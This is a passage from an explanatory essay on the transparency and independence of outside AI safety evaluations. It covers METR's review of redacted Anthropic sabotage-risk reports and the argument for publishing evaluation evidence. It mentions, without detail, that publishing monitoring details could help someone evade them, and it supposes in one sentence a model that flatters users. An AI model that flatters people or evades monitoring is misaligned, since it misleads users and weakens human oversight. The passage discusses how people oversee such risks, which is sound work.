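Some secrecy is reasonable. A detailed account of how a company trains its models might help a competitor go faster, and an account of its monitoring might help someone evade it. Outsiders can check whether a company is using these risks as an excuse to withhold more than it needs to. METR compared the full and public versions of a 2025 Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage, and found that the company's published reasons justified the redactions on balance. METR (2026) repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6, again with the unredacted report, and tried to mark where unpublished evidence had influenced METR's own conclusions.

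These checks help readers trust that a company isn't hiding bad news, but they don't let readers judge the evidence for themselves. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, considers independent judgement the more important goal. Cotra argues that nobody yet knows how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, so evaluators have little to "verify" and should instead publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists would then have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but not that they had made the right judgement on every hard question.

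Publishing the evidence would also let people judge the evaluators. If a company releases only a verdict, readers can't tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one. Cotra concedes that METR itself falls short of the ideal. Its report on the Hugging Face incident has an appendix on methods but doesn't include the prompts or code that METR used. The November assessment falls further short because most of its best evidence is redacted, which was not METR's choice.

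Who pays the evaluators and who chooses them also matters. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company they assess. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire and that Goodfire declined. METR has no such tie, but it now works inside both laboratories. A weakness in its methods could mislead readers about both companies and would make two reassuring reports weaker evidence than they appear.

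Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, told a conference in October that access isn't enough without suitable expertise, and that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare, according to EconoTimes. Some tests also can't be repeated without a model's weights. Transluce plans to document its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If other evaluators did the same, readers could at least see which of two reports was based on better access.

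### Judgements that leave no trace

A laboratory could do everything described so far and still reach the wrong conclusion. Its records would show that Osei chose the benchmarks and Lindqvist approved them, but not whether a model that stops flattering people on those benchmarks will also stop when a user's health or savings are at stake. Osei and Lindqvist may have thought hard about that and been mistaken.

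Planted errors can't measure how well reviewers handle such judgements, because planting an error requires knowing the right answer. Random re-checks don't help either if the person repeating the work shares the original assumption. Even an embedded evaluator with full access would have to make the same kind of judgement.

Records still help here because they show which parts of the research rest on judgement. A reader who can see that a calculation has been repeated on fresh data needn't spend time on it, and can instead ask why anyone believes the benchmark predicts real-world behaviour. The laboratory could also have several experts write down their answers to that question before they see the agents' draft or each other's views. If the experts disagree widely, the safety assessment should be less confident than any one of them. Agreement would be more reassuring, though experts can agree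 and still be wrong, as nineteenth-century physicists were about the aether.
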